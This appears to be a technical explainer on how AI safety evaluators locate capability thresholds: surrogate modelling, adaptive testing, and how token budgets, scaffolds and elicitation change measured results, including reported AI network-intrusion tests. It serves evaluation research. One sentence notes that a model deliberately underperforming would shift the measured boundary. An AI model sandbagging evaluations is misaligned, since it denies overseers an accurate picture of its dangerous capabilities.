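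Engineers normally refit the length scale after each test. A shorter one would reduce the overshoot but make the surrogate less certain everywhere else. Halving the length scale raises the standard deviation from 0.17 to 0.59 at the midpoint between two tests one unit apart, so the search needs more tests in regions where nothing changes. *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes* (Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy, 2023) describes this as a compromise between oversmoothing the drop and undersmoothing the flat parts.

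An ordinary Gaussian process can smooth across a jump even when the jump is obvious. *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) shows this on a benchmark with two smooth regions separated by a jump 6.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. *Cluster, Classify, Regress* (2019) makes the more general point that any continuous approximation of a discontinuous function is poor, with errors typically concentrated around the jump. For an AI evaluator, errors there do the most damage because the jump is also the capability boundary.

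### Learning the class instead of the value

Since a function can jump over p* without ever equalling it, Betti and colleagues discard the values and keep only a label for each test, safe or dangerous. They fit a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with as wide a gap as possible. Its decision function is

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b,

where yᵢ is the label of test i (here +1 for safe and −1 for dangerous), k is a kernel, and b is a constant. The sign of f gives the class, and the boundary is where f is zero. The weights αᵢ are zero for most tests. The remaining tests, called support vectors, are the ones close enough to the boundary to determine its position.

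With the five results above and the same kernel, the classifier is

f(x) = 22.7 × [k(0.2, x) − k(0.5, x)].

Only the tests at 0.2 and 0.5 are support vectors. The boundary lies halfway between them, at 0.35, and f(1.5) is −4.0, so the classifier correctly labels that point dangerous. It is wrong only between 0.3 and 0.35. The classifier avoids the overshoot because f only has to be at least 1 at the safe tests and at most −1 at the dangerous ones, whereas the Gaussian process has to match every value exactly.

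Discarding the values loses useful information when g is smooth, because a result far above the threshold then suggests that the boundary is not close. Betti and colleagues accept that regression is more efficient on such problems. A classifier also has to learn a new boundary if the threshold changes, although the old boundary is a useful starting point if the change is small. Changing the threshold matters less at a true jump, because if p(x) goes from 2% to 60% in one step, every p* between those values gives the same boundary.

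### The rolling ball, the genetic switch and the dam break

The usual way to choose tests for a support vector machine is to pick the points closest to the estimated boundary. Betti and colleagues found that this tends to cluster the tests along one stretch of the boundary. They instead treat the boundary as the floor of a valley whose height is proportional to f(x)². A simulated particle sliding through the valley without friction stays near the floor but can travel a long way along it. This technique, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, generates 2,000 candidates in each round. The method then picks a batch of five or ten that are far from one another and from earlier tests. In a timing trial with up to ten inputs, generating candidates took about a minute over a whole search of 200 tests.

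They tried the method on three simulations with abrupt or very steep changes:

- A disk rolls over terrain with two wells, between two walls that bounce it back. It comes to rest in one well or the other, so its final position jumps. The inputs are the launch speed, the friction and the bounciness of the walls.
- In a model of a genetic switch in bacteria, two genes suppress each other until one dominates. Four inputs determine which gene wins.
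- A dam breaks and water floods over an underwater hill. The output is how long some of the water beyond the hill's peak flows faster than waves can travel on its surface, with a threshold of 0.2 seconds. The inputs are the two initial water levels, the roughness of the bed and the position of the hill.

They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classification:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

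TP is the number of points correctly placed above the threshold, FP the number wrongly placed above it, and FN the number wrongly placed below it. The comparison methods included two searches with ordinary Gaussian processes, one that used the straddle heuristic and one that tested wherever the surrogate was most uncertain.

| Simulation | Inputs | Initial tests | Total budget | Gaussian-process regression |
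|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling ball | 3 | 20 | 250 | Good early on, but straddle never reached 0.97 |
| Genetic switch | 4 | 30 | 250 | Never reached 0.95 |
| Dam break | 4 | 30 | 200 | Struggled to reach an acceptable accuracy |

The results cover 200 different starts for each of the first two simulations and 50 for the dam break. On the genetic switch, the new method was the only one to reach 0.99 in more than a negligible share of runs. On the rolling ball, it did about as well as a simpler classifier that also spread out its tests, so the choice between classification and regression mattered more there than how a method explored.

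These scores need careful interpretation in an AI evaluation because F1 weights missed dangerous configurations and false alarms equally. A classifier with no false alarms would score 0.95 even if it missed 9.5% of dangerous configurations, and 0.99 if it missed 2%. Classifiers can also have respectable F1 scores despite missing whole stretches of the boundary, as some did on a wavy curve with two inputs. Betti and colleagues detected this by also measuring the largest distance between the true and estimated boundaries.

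On the most sharply curved boundary Betti and colleagues tried, random sampling was at first the best method by both measures. A search that follows an estimated boundary depends on that estimate, which can be too crude after a few dozen tests. They suggest a larger initial design for such cases, but an evaluator would have to know beforehand that the boundary was complicated.

All the regression searches used ordinary Gaussian processes, so the comparison doesn't rule out a surrogate designed for jumps. The simulations were also deterministic, so every label was correct. In an AI evaluation where p(x) jumps from 2% to 60%, ten runs per configuration are enough to get nearly all the labels right. Calling a configuration dangerous after at least two successes would mislabel 1.6% of those below the jump and 0.2% of those above it. A budget of 250 configurations would then take 2,500 runs and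 produce a few wrong labels, which the method has no special way to handle.

### Detecting the edge first

Gorodetsky and Marzouk (2014), in *Efficient Localization of Discontinuities in Complex Computational Simulations*, also use a support vector machine, but they begin with a step that measures the jump itself. The technique, polynomial annihilation, combines neighbouring results in such a way that any smooth trend cancels out. With three equally spaced tests along one axis, a simple version estimates the jump between the second and third as

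jump ≈ g₁ − 2g₂ + g₃.

The same formula works on success probabilities. Rates of 10%, 20% and 30% give zero because the rise is steady, while rates of 2%, 2% and 60% give 58 percentage points. An evaluator can therefore tell a steep climb from a jump without first choosing p*. However, the formula amplifies noise. If the true rate is 20% at all three points and each estimate comes from 20 runs, the result has a standard error of about 22 points, so a flat curve could easily look like a moderate jump.

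Once the method has found a few edges, it labels the nearby tests by which side of the jump they are on, fits the classifier and adds tests close to the estimated boundary. Gorodetsky and Marzouk tried it on a version of the genetic switch with four inputs. It reached a 1% classification error after 127 tests on average and 0.1% after 257. Two earlier methods, which surround the jump with a dense grid of tests, needed 31,379 and 91,250 tests to reach 1%.

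Most of this saving came from the boundary being almost flat, since a support vector machine needs few points to describe a nearly flat surface. Betti and colleagues used different settings for the same switch and varied the inputs over a wider range, and few of their runs reached an F1 score of 0.99 with 250 tests. The two measures of accuracy differ, but the contrast suggests that the number of tests that is enough for one problem may not be enough for another, even when the equations are the same.

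Gorodetsky and Marzouk also measured how the number of tests grew with the number of inputs, using a curved boundary with two to ten inputs. When they searched for edges until no more refinement was possible, the number of tests grew exponentially, and with more than three inputs the search accounted for nearly all of them. Stopping the search after 10 or 20 edge points and using the classifier for the rest took several orders of magnitude fewer tests at the higher dimensions and reached the same 99% accuracy. The jump was about the same size everywhere on this boundary, so measuring it at a few places was enough.

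### A separate surrogate for each side

A classifier gives the boundary but doesn't predict success probabilities. An evaluator who also wants those can divide the space at the jump and fit an ordinary Gaussian process to each part. To do this, Moustapha and Sudret (2022), in *Learning non-stationary and discontinuous functions using clustering, classification and Gaussian process modelling*, group the tests by inputs and results together, with a method that chooses the number of groups automatically. They then train a support vector machine to predict which group a new point belongs to, and fit a Gaussian process within each group.

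One experiment used the two-bar structure that snaps through. A single Gaussian process predicted displacements throughout the range between the two positions, although the real structure never rests there. The three-stage method reduced the error, often by orders of magnitude. Another experiment used a tent-like fabric roof with ten inputs. The largest force on its supports occurred in one of two places, and its size differed greatly between them. The method beat a single Gaussian process at every design size from 100 to 500 simulations, except on one error measure at 100, where the errors from a few points assigned to the wrong group outweighed the improvement elsewhere.

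The remaining errors in these two experiments came mostly from points assigned to the wrong group. Moustapha and Sudret's method can reduce the effect of these mistakes by averaging the groups' predictions, weighted by the probability that a point belongs to each. This often lowers the average error, but it is risky near a threshold. Suppose a configuration has a 30% chance of being on the dangerous side of a jump from 2% to 60%. The weighted average is 19.4%, just below a p* of 20%, so the evaluator would class the configuration as safe. Its actual success probability is either 2% or 60%, so the 30% chance that it is dangerous is more useful than the average.

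All their designs were fixed in advance, so the experiments don't show how many tests an adaptive version would save. *Gaussian process emulation for discontinuous response surfaces* (2018) uses a similar combination, with one Gaussian process for the class and another for the values, and adds an adaptive search. It applies the method to models of the heart's electrical activity. Choosing tests adaptively gave more accurate results than adding them at random, but the improvement slowed after about 400 added tests.

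Treed Gaussian processes repeatedly split the input space, one input at a time, and fit a separate surrogate to each piece. This would suit a scaffold that starts to work at a particular token budget, because a single split on that axis would separate the two regimes. It is less suitable when inputs trade off against each other. If a model can make up for less fine-tuning with more tokens, the boundary is diagonal or curved, and the splits have to approximate it with a staircase. Park (2021), in *Gaussian Process Model for Estimating Piecewise Continuous Regression Functions*, points out that many of the resulting pieces contain very few tests.

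Park's own method, the jump Gaussian process, divides only the tests near the point being predicted, not the whole space. It takes the nearest tests, for example the closest 25, and looks for a straight line that splits them into two groups with different behaviour. It then sets the covariance across the line to zero, so only tests on the same side as the point affect the prediction. If a single surrogate fits all the nearby results better, the method ignores the line.

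Park tested this method on four functions with two inputs and 500 noisy results each. Near the boundaries, its average error was about half that of a method that used all nearby results without a split. Relative to the reported standard deviations, the errors were about the same for both methods, so the split did not make the reported uncertainty more trustworthy. Park's method was less accurate near a sharp corner and in a narrow region between two others, because no single straight line can separate the results there. A narrow band of dangerous configurations with safe ones on both sides would be a narrow region of this kind.

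Flowers, Franck and colleagues simplify the approach in *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025). They choose the size of each neighbourhood separately and add an input that records whether a point seems to belong to the high or low group. Each change greatly improved predictions on its own, and combining them improved predictions further. But these methods need enough results near every point. With only 60 tests, the nearest 25 make up over 40% of the data, so they are a much less local sample than they would be with 500 tests.

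### Stretching the inputs with deep Gaussian processes

A capability may also rise very steeply without a true jump. A deep Gaussian process can handle such a slope by passing the inputs through one layer of Gaussian processes before another makes the prediction. The first layer stretches the input space where the function changes quickly and compresses it where the function changes little. The function is smoother in this warped space, so the second layer can use a single length scale. Because the right amount of stretching is unknown, Booth and colleagues average over thousands of possible warpings.

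They chose new tests by balancing uncertainty about a point's class with uncertainty about its value. Their main measure was sensitivity, the share of true failures that the surrogate classifies as failures. Sensitivity suits AI evaluation better than F1 because one minus the sensitivity is the share of dangerous configurations that the surrogate wrongly classifies as safe. However, a surrogate that classified every configuration as dangerous would have perfect sensitivity.

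The deep Gaussian process had the highest median sensitivity on a function with two flat areas and a steep drop between them, both with two inputs and 30 tests and with five inputs and 150 tests. With five inputs, a leading search method that used an ordinary Gaussian process sometimes did worse than a fixed design with the same number of tests, because its tests clustered. Adding a third layer to the deep Gaussian process didn't improve the typical result on the two-input function, and it made the worst results worse.

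The most realistic test was a seven-input simulation of air flowing past a wing section at close to the speed of sound. A fixed design of 500 simulations took nearly 20 hours. The adaptive search with a deep Gaussian process did better with as few as 200 simulations and saved almost 12 hours. All the failures were at high speeds and low angles to the airflow, so the search could concentrate on that part of the input space.

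Booth and colleagues advise against a deep Gaussian process when the function is equally smooth everywhere, because the extra flexibility can make it fit accidental patterns. An ordinary Gaussian process may also be enough if the failure region is very small or its edge is simple. Their simulations had no noise, whereas success rates estimated from a few runs each are noisy, so a deep Gaussian process could fit a steep slope to a lucky batch of runs.

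### Known axes and isolated regions

If an evaluator knows that capability jumps somewhere on the compute axis and that more compute never reduces it, bisection can locate the jump without any of these surrogates. But dangerous configurations can also form an isolated region among safe ones, such as an unusual scaffold that works only with one style of prompt. Tests outside that region don't reveal it, however many are run.

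One of Gorodetsky and Marzouk's experiments shows how much the starting point can matter. They tested a function of 20 inputs whose value jumped inside a small region that depended on only three of them. Their method traced the region's edge with about 475 tests, to 93% accuracy near the boundary, while an earlier method needed on the order of 10,000. But the search started at the centre of the space, which was inside the region. The region fills only about 0.1% of the space, so 475 random tests would have had a 62% chance of missing it.

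A support vector machine does not reveal such a gap. Far from all the support vectors, the kernel terms in f(x) vanish, leaving only the constant b, so the classifier puts every remote region in the same class whether or not anyone has tested there. Betti and colleagues say their method improves the boundary of a region the initial tests have already found, and that there is no obvious reason it would discover another. Cross-validation, which checks predictions against tests held out of the fit, doesn't reveal the gap either. Gorodetsky and Marzouk rejected it as a stopping rule because their tests cluster around the parts of the boundary already found, and accuracy there doesn't indicate accuracy along the rest of the boundary.

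Gaussian processes give higher uncertainty where they have little data, but the search doesn't always use that information. Many searches choose the point with the highest entropy, which measures uncertainty about the point's class and ranks points in the same order as U. As a result, they tend to stay near the first boundary they find. In an example in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2024), the surrogate is very uncertain at one end of the input range, but the entropy there is low because the predicted values are far from the threshold.

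Cole, Gramacy and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability*, reduce the problem by accepting local maxima of entropy as test points, rather than requiring the global maximum. Their search found multiple failure regions better than earlier methods did. However, it tests only where the surrogate is uncertain about the class, so it can miss an isolated failure region in an area that the surrogate confidently classes as safe.

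The fallback is to spread some tests randomly over the whole space, regardless of the surrogate. By the earlier formula for a run of failures, 50 random tests have a 95% chance of hitting an island that covers 5.8% of the space. The same chance requires 299 tests for an island that covers 1% and about 3,000 for one that covers 0.1%.

When success depends on chance, running many configurations once is better than running a few repeatedly. Suppose an island covers 1% of the space, with a success probability of 60% inside and 2% outside. If we run 50 random configurations ten times each, there is only about a 40% chance that any of them is in the island. If we instead run 500 random configurations once each, there is a 95% chance of at least one success inside it. We would also see about ten successes outside, but ten more runs of each successful configuration would usually be enough to show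 which ones are in the island. This plan is less attractive if every configuration needs its own fine-tuning run.

Monotonicity can also rule out some islands. If more compute never reduces success, testing each combination of scaffold and prompt at the largest compute budget would reveal any dangerous region that begins at a smaller budget. The evaluator would still have to try every scaffold and prompt style, or assume that the untested ones resemble those already tested.

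## How measured capability changes with compute, scaffolding and elicitation

In 2026, researchers measured how much more capability a model shows when evaluators give it more inference compute, change its scaffold or elicit it differently. Inference compute is the compute a model uses while it works on a task, rather than during training. Whether adding more can ever reduce success depends partly on how the evaluator scores a run.

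### Gains from larger token budgets

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied the effect of the token budget by testing 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on seven benchmarks. Six of the models attempted five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and expert knowledge, with five runs per task under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model was told after every answer whether it was right. In the other, it received only an acknowledgement. The model could keep submitting answers until it ran out of tokens, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were equivalent.

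For cybersecurity, the team reused earlier AISI data, which also had five runs per task. Ten models had used up to 50 million tokens per run on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to obtain a hidden piece of text. Five models had used up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

The table compares results at the budgets evaluators usually allow with results at the study's budget caps. Gains are averages over six models, in percentage points. The last column shows each gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

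| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
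| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The measured gain on TerminalBench was small, but the budget was capped at only 1.4 times the usual amount, and the success rate was still climbing almost as fast as on FrontierMath. Raising the budget more than 600-fold made almost no difference on HealthBench. The averages for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 tasks.

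McFadyen and colleagues class a curve as still rising if its slope over the last doubling of the token budget is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at the cap of 50 million tokens. The standard is easy to meet, because each model made 355 runs and only two of them need to first succeed in the second half of the budget. The cap was therefore too low to find these models' limits, but the classification doesn't indicate how far away those limits were.

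On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed stuck at a low level, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the attack on average.

Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in budget on the capture-the-flag tasks. An evaluator who set a surrogate's slope using last year's models would therefore underestimate how newer models perform with large budgets. Published scores are not much help, because 42 of the 61 sources on these benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token budget, so an evaluator couldn't tell how much compute their results required.

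### Steps and averages

Within a single run, success over tokens is a step. If run i first reaches its final score sᵢ after κᵢ tokens, McFadyen and colleagues record its score at a budget of t tokens as

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if t ≥ κᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

On a pass-or-fail task, sᵢ is 1 if any answer in the run was correct and 0 otherwise. The published curves look smooth because they average these steps from 0 to 1 over many tasks and runs.

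A smooth rise in average success can hide abrupt jumps on individual tasks. Suppose a model never solves a task below some threshold token budget and always solves it above that threshold. If the thresholds for 100 tasks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10,000 to 10 million tokens, the average success rate rises steadily by about 33 percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget. The average would look the same if success on every task climbed steadily over that range.

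A smooth benchmark curve is therefore no evidence that p(x) is smooth for a particular hazardous task. To find out, an evaluator has to run that task repeatedly and measure the spread of κ. The boundary is close to a jump if 20 runs all succeed between 8 and 10 million tokens, and gradual if their successes are scattered between 100,000 and 10 million. With only five runs per task, the AISI data give at most a rough idea of this spread.

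Cumulative curves can never fall, because a run that succeeds once is counted as a success from then on. McFadyen and colleagues also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last answer, and solve rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

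Cumulative scoring suits tasks whose success is obvious, such as breaking into a database, because an attacker can stop as soon as the model succeeds. It overstates how much the model helps a novice who asks for a laboratory protocol and can't tell which of six versions would work. For that user, it may be better to score only the last answer, and p(x) could then fall as the budget grows. Help with choosing an answer would narrow the gap between the two scores. In a small pilot, a language model that picked the best of several answers recovered much of the lost performance on some benchmarks.

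### One long run covers every smaller budget

If evaluators record how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, they don't have to repeat the runs at smaller budgets. Suppose five runs are capped at 50 million tokens, and two of them succeed, after 3 million and 12 million. The estimated success probability is zero for budgets below 3 million, 20% from 3 to 12 million, and 40% from 12 to 50 million. A run capped at 10 million would have been identical up to that point, so a separate set of runs with that cap would only add more data of the same kind.

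The earlier example, with six compute budgets for every combination of scaffold and elicitation method, took 7,080 runs. If the budgets differ only in the number of tokens, running each combination only at the largest budget takes 1,180 runs. This saves a smaller share of the tokens than of the runs, because the dropped runs have smaller budgets. With budgets that double from 1 million to 32 million tokens, one run at each budget uses up to 63 million tokens in total, compared with 32 million for the longest run alone.

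A run at one token budget also contains the results at smaller budgets, so an evaluator doesn't need bisection or a learning function to search over token budgets. The evaluator can keep those methods for scaffolds, prompts and amounts of fine-tuning data, where a result at one setting doesn't contain the results at the others.

McFadyen and colleagues also used their existing runs to estimate how often a model would succeed if it split a fixed budget across ten short runs instead of using it all on one long run. At the cap, splitting the budget raised estimated success on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath when the budget was split. An evaluator who reports only the success rate of single long runs could therefore miss some capability, at least on tasks that consist of separate questions.

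Runs with different caps can be combined as well. Suppose ten runs stop at 10 million tokens and another ten at 50 million. By 10 million, four of the 20 have succeeded. Of the eight that continue, two succeed later. The estimated success probability at 50 million tokens is

1 − (16/20) × (6/8) = 40%.

Counting six successes in 20 runs would give a success rate of 30%, which is too low because eight of the failed runs were never given the larger budget. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial before it ends, accounts for such runs.

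In such data, estimates at different budgets come from the same runs, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the true success probability is 10% at one budget and 20% at a larger one, the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.67. The earlier noise adjustment adds a variance to each diagonal entry of K, which treats the errors as independent and would make the surrogate overconfident. For budgets t₁ < t₂ and n runs, the evaluator should also add a covariance of p(t₁)(1 − p(t₂))/n to the matching off-diagonal entries.

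### When a long run is not enough

The shortcut works only if a run with a large budget begins exactly as a run with a small one would. But an agent that knows its budget might survey a whole network before attacking if it has 100 million tokens, and try the most obvious weakness first if it has 1 million. The long run would then underestimate success at small budgets, and evaluators who want those figures would need some short runs. The same problem arises if the scaffold changes with the budget, for example by allowing more reasoning at each step when the budget is larger.

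Measured capability also depends on feedback. If a run ends at the first correct answer because the software confirmed that answer, the result doesn't represent an attacker who gets no such confirmation.

Some runs also end long before the token cap. Without feedback, between 92% and 100% of runs on four of the five main benchmarks stopped because the model kept repeating an answer. TerminalBench was the only benchmark where a large share of runs, 34%, ran out of tokens. A higher cap would not have helped the runs that stopped early. To learn whether more compute could help those runs, an evaluator would have to change the prompt or the scaffold so that the model kept trying new approaches.

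A run that fails at its token cap does not by itself show that the model would fail with a larger budget. Suppose 20 runs all fail within 10 million tokens, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at that budget at 14%. If a model that has not yet succeeded is equally likely to do so in each further 10 million tokens, the limit at 100 million is 78%. If the model spends most of its early tokens on preparation, the true rate could be even higher. An evaluator worried about an attacker with 100 million tokens therefore needs at least some runs of that length.

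### Differences between scaffolds

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on general-assistant questions that involve web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The plan was for five models to attempt 53 easier and 86 harder questions three times each in every scaffold, and 5,907 runs were completed. In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. McFadyen and colleagues used this type throughout. The second scaffold splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress, with the same model in all three roles. In the third, planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan before using any tools.

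The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs spoiled by a software fault that affected only the Anthropic models.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

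On the harder questions, Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. The gap falls from 28 points to 14 if the spoiled runs count as failures. The smallest gaps in the table could be chance, since even equally good scaffolds would show some gap between best and worst. ReAct also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so comparisons with it mix the effects of tools and structure.

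The other two scaffolds had identical tools, and their ranking depended on the model. On the easier questions, Haiku scored 23% with planner-then-executor, clearly its worst result, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 both scored about 84%. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Anthropic models, this was true for the easier questions but not for the harder ones.

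A scaffold's average effect can hide opposite effects on different models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct prompting with three scaffolds in 60,112 evaluations of six models, using benchmarks for traits such as bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate copies of the model and lowered the average by 7.3 points. But on the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

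Much of the map-reduce effect occurred because the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up multiple-choice questions. These benchmarks measure behaviour, not hazardous capability, but a scaffold could garble a capability test in the same way. An evaluator who saw only the final score might then wrongly attribute the failure to a limit of the model.

Public leaderboards show even larger gaps, though they control less for other differences. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a coding scaffold and 34% with a general-purpose one. With the same change of scaffold, GPT-5 dropped from 46% to 12%. On another leaderboard, where every model used the same scaffold, the top six models scored within 4.9 points of one another.

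Some evidence suggests that the choice of scaffold matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 34% and 54% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73% and 78%. The comparison is loose because the Opus range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models. *Beyond the Model* (2026) also finds that scaffolds help stronger models less on software tasks, but the benefit doesn't decline steadily as models improve. It suggests that very weak models can't use a complex scaffold and strong ones often don't need one.

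If that is right, scaffolds matter most for tasks near the edge of a model's ability, which fits Starace's results for Opus. A capability boundary lies among these tasks, so small scaffold effects on easy benchmarks are weak evidence that scaffolds have little effect on the boundary.

Researchers disagree about whether scaffolds change the ranking of models. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings reversed, while Starace cites one of more than 70 in which the order stayed stable but the scores became hard to predict. A stable order would help an evaluator tell which of two models is more dangerous, but not whether either has reached p*.

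These results mean that a surrogate's correlation T(a, b), estimated on one model, may be wrong for its successor, and is likely to be least reliable when the successor comes from another company. It would be safer to start with a few long runs in every plausible scaffold than with many runs in one. McFadyen and colleagues acknowledge that their curves come from a single simple scaffold and are lower bounds on what better elicitation could achieve.

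### Feedback, effort and fine-tuning

Even within one scaffold, small changes in procedure can greatly change measured capability. In the AISI study, letting the model answer Humanity's Last Exam questions more than once raised success by 9 points over the first answer when it got no feedback, and by 25 points when it was told whether each answer was right. Feedback made less difference on the two software benchmarks and FrontierMath. Evaluators should test the case with feedback, because an attacker who can easily check results, for instance by seeing whether an exploit runs, has similar information.

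General effort in elicitation can matter as much as the scaffold. Starace cites 2025 work by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software tasks with low elicitation and 62% with high elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by the evaluation organization METR that differences in elicitation on some agent tasks were much larger than differences between model versions. Effort is also hard to apply evenly. For one set of its measurements, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time on scaffolds for two models and less on the rest, so any difference between models could partly reflect how much effort each one received.

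The effects of different kinds of elicitation may depend on each other. Better tools, for example, could make up for a weak prompt, or be useless without a good one. As an illustration, Gringras and Salahshoor multiply published estimates of separate effects to suggest that a poorly elicited system might show only about 12% of the capability of a well-elicited one. They warn that the calculation assumes independent effects and that several of the estimates also include a change of model. An evaluator therefore needs some tests that change two or three things at once, because a surrogate can't learn how the effects interact from one-at-a-time comparisons.

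The long-run shortcut partly works for fine-tuning. A developer who trains a model on 10,000 examples can save copies after 1,000 and 3,000 and test all three versions from one training run. The earlier copies don't exactly match models trained on only 1,000 or 3,000 examples, because developers usually shrink the adjustments during training on a schedule that depends on its planned length. The shortcut also reduces only the amount of training, since the evaluator must still run each saved copy on the task.

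As noted earlier, deliberate underperformance by a model would shift the whole measured boundary.

### The Zero Energy result

In December 2026, AISI published a result that looks like a jump between successive models. The test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, with a twelfth run lost to an infrastructure fault, and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

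The test conditions define which configurations these results describe:

- AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't apply to the public versions.
- The network had automated security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to attacks.
- The models had no internet access.
- A setup error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. In effect, they began as attackers who already had a foothold.

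The current result shows what the Astra models can do once inside, but not how often they would get in. AISI plans to test starting from outside and starting with a foothold separately in the next version.

With so few runs, the success probabilities are uncertain. The formula for a run of failures can be adapted to successes, and gives a 95% lower limit on the success probability of 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For GPT-5.6 Sol, even twelve straight failures would be consistent with a success probability of up to 22%. Thesis9 reports AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

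GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both scored 100%, but the median successful run cost about $429 with the first and $168 with the second. Because every completed run succeeded, the median is also the budget at which the estimated success probability reaches 50%. At that threshold, the boundary therefore fell by a factor of about 2.6 in cost between the two models. An evaluator with the full records could locate the boundary for any other threshold in the same way, without another run.

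### Are the jumps real?

Some researchers argue that sudden gains come largely from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the attack in about 1% of runs, and one that completes each step 99% of the time finishes it in 82%. An evaluator who recorded only complete attacks would see a sudden jump, while one who counted completed steps would see steady improvement. Real agents can retry failed steps, so this arithmetic is only a rough guide to a task like Zero Energy.

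Other tests of the same models support part of this argument. The security company Irregular tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, in which models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on a set of longer attack scenarios called CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
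| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

The model that never solved Zero Energy already had considerable ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found that it could discover and exploit serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems, and that it solved 7 of 11 long scenarios at least once. These results would have given an evaluator some warning that a harder network might soon be compromised.

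The improvement between the two models was nevertheless large. On the hidden-score scale used earlier for pass-or-fail results, the rise on easy FrontierCyber challenges is about 1.4 units. The same rise on a single task would raise the success probability from 10% to 55%, or from 24% to 76%. It could explain a steep change on Zero Energy, but it is barely large enough to explain one as steep as AISI observed. Averages over many tasks tend to understate the change on individual tasks, so the two sets of results may still be compatible.

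Earlier results on The Last Ones look more gradual. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. The difference could easily be due to chance, but both versions succeeded in only some attempts. AISI tested no model with such mixed results on Zero Energy. Neighbouring models may differ greatly in capability, so steady improvement during the development of GPT-6 Astra would have looked the same as a jump.

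The scoring argument is strongest as advice about measurement. If success on individual steps improves steadily, an evaluator who records those steps can see that the boundary is approaching. A record of how far GPT-5.6 Sol got in its failed runs would help to show whether that was possible here. But recording steps doesn't make the danger more gradual, because an attacker who completes only half the steps needed to steal a company's database doesn't get the data. For such a task, p(x) is the chance of complete success, and it can be steep even when every underlying skill improves smoothly.

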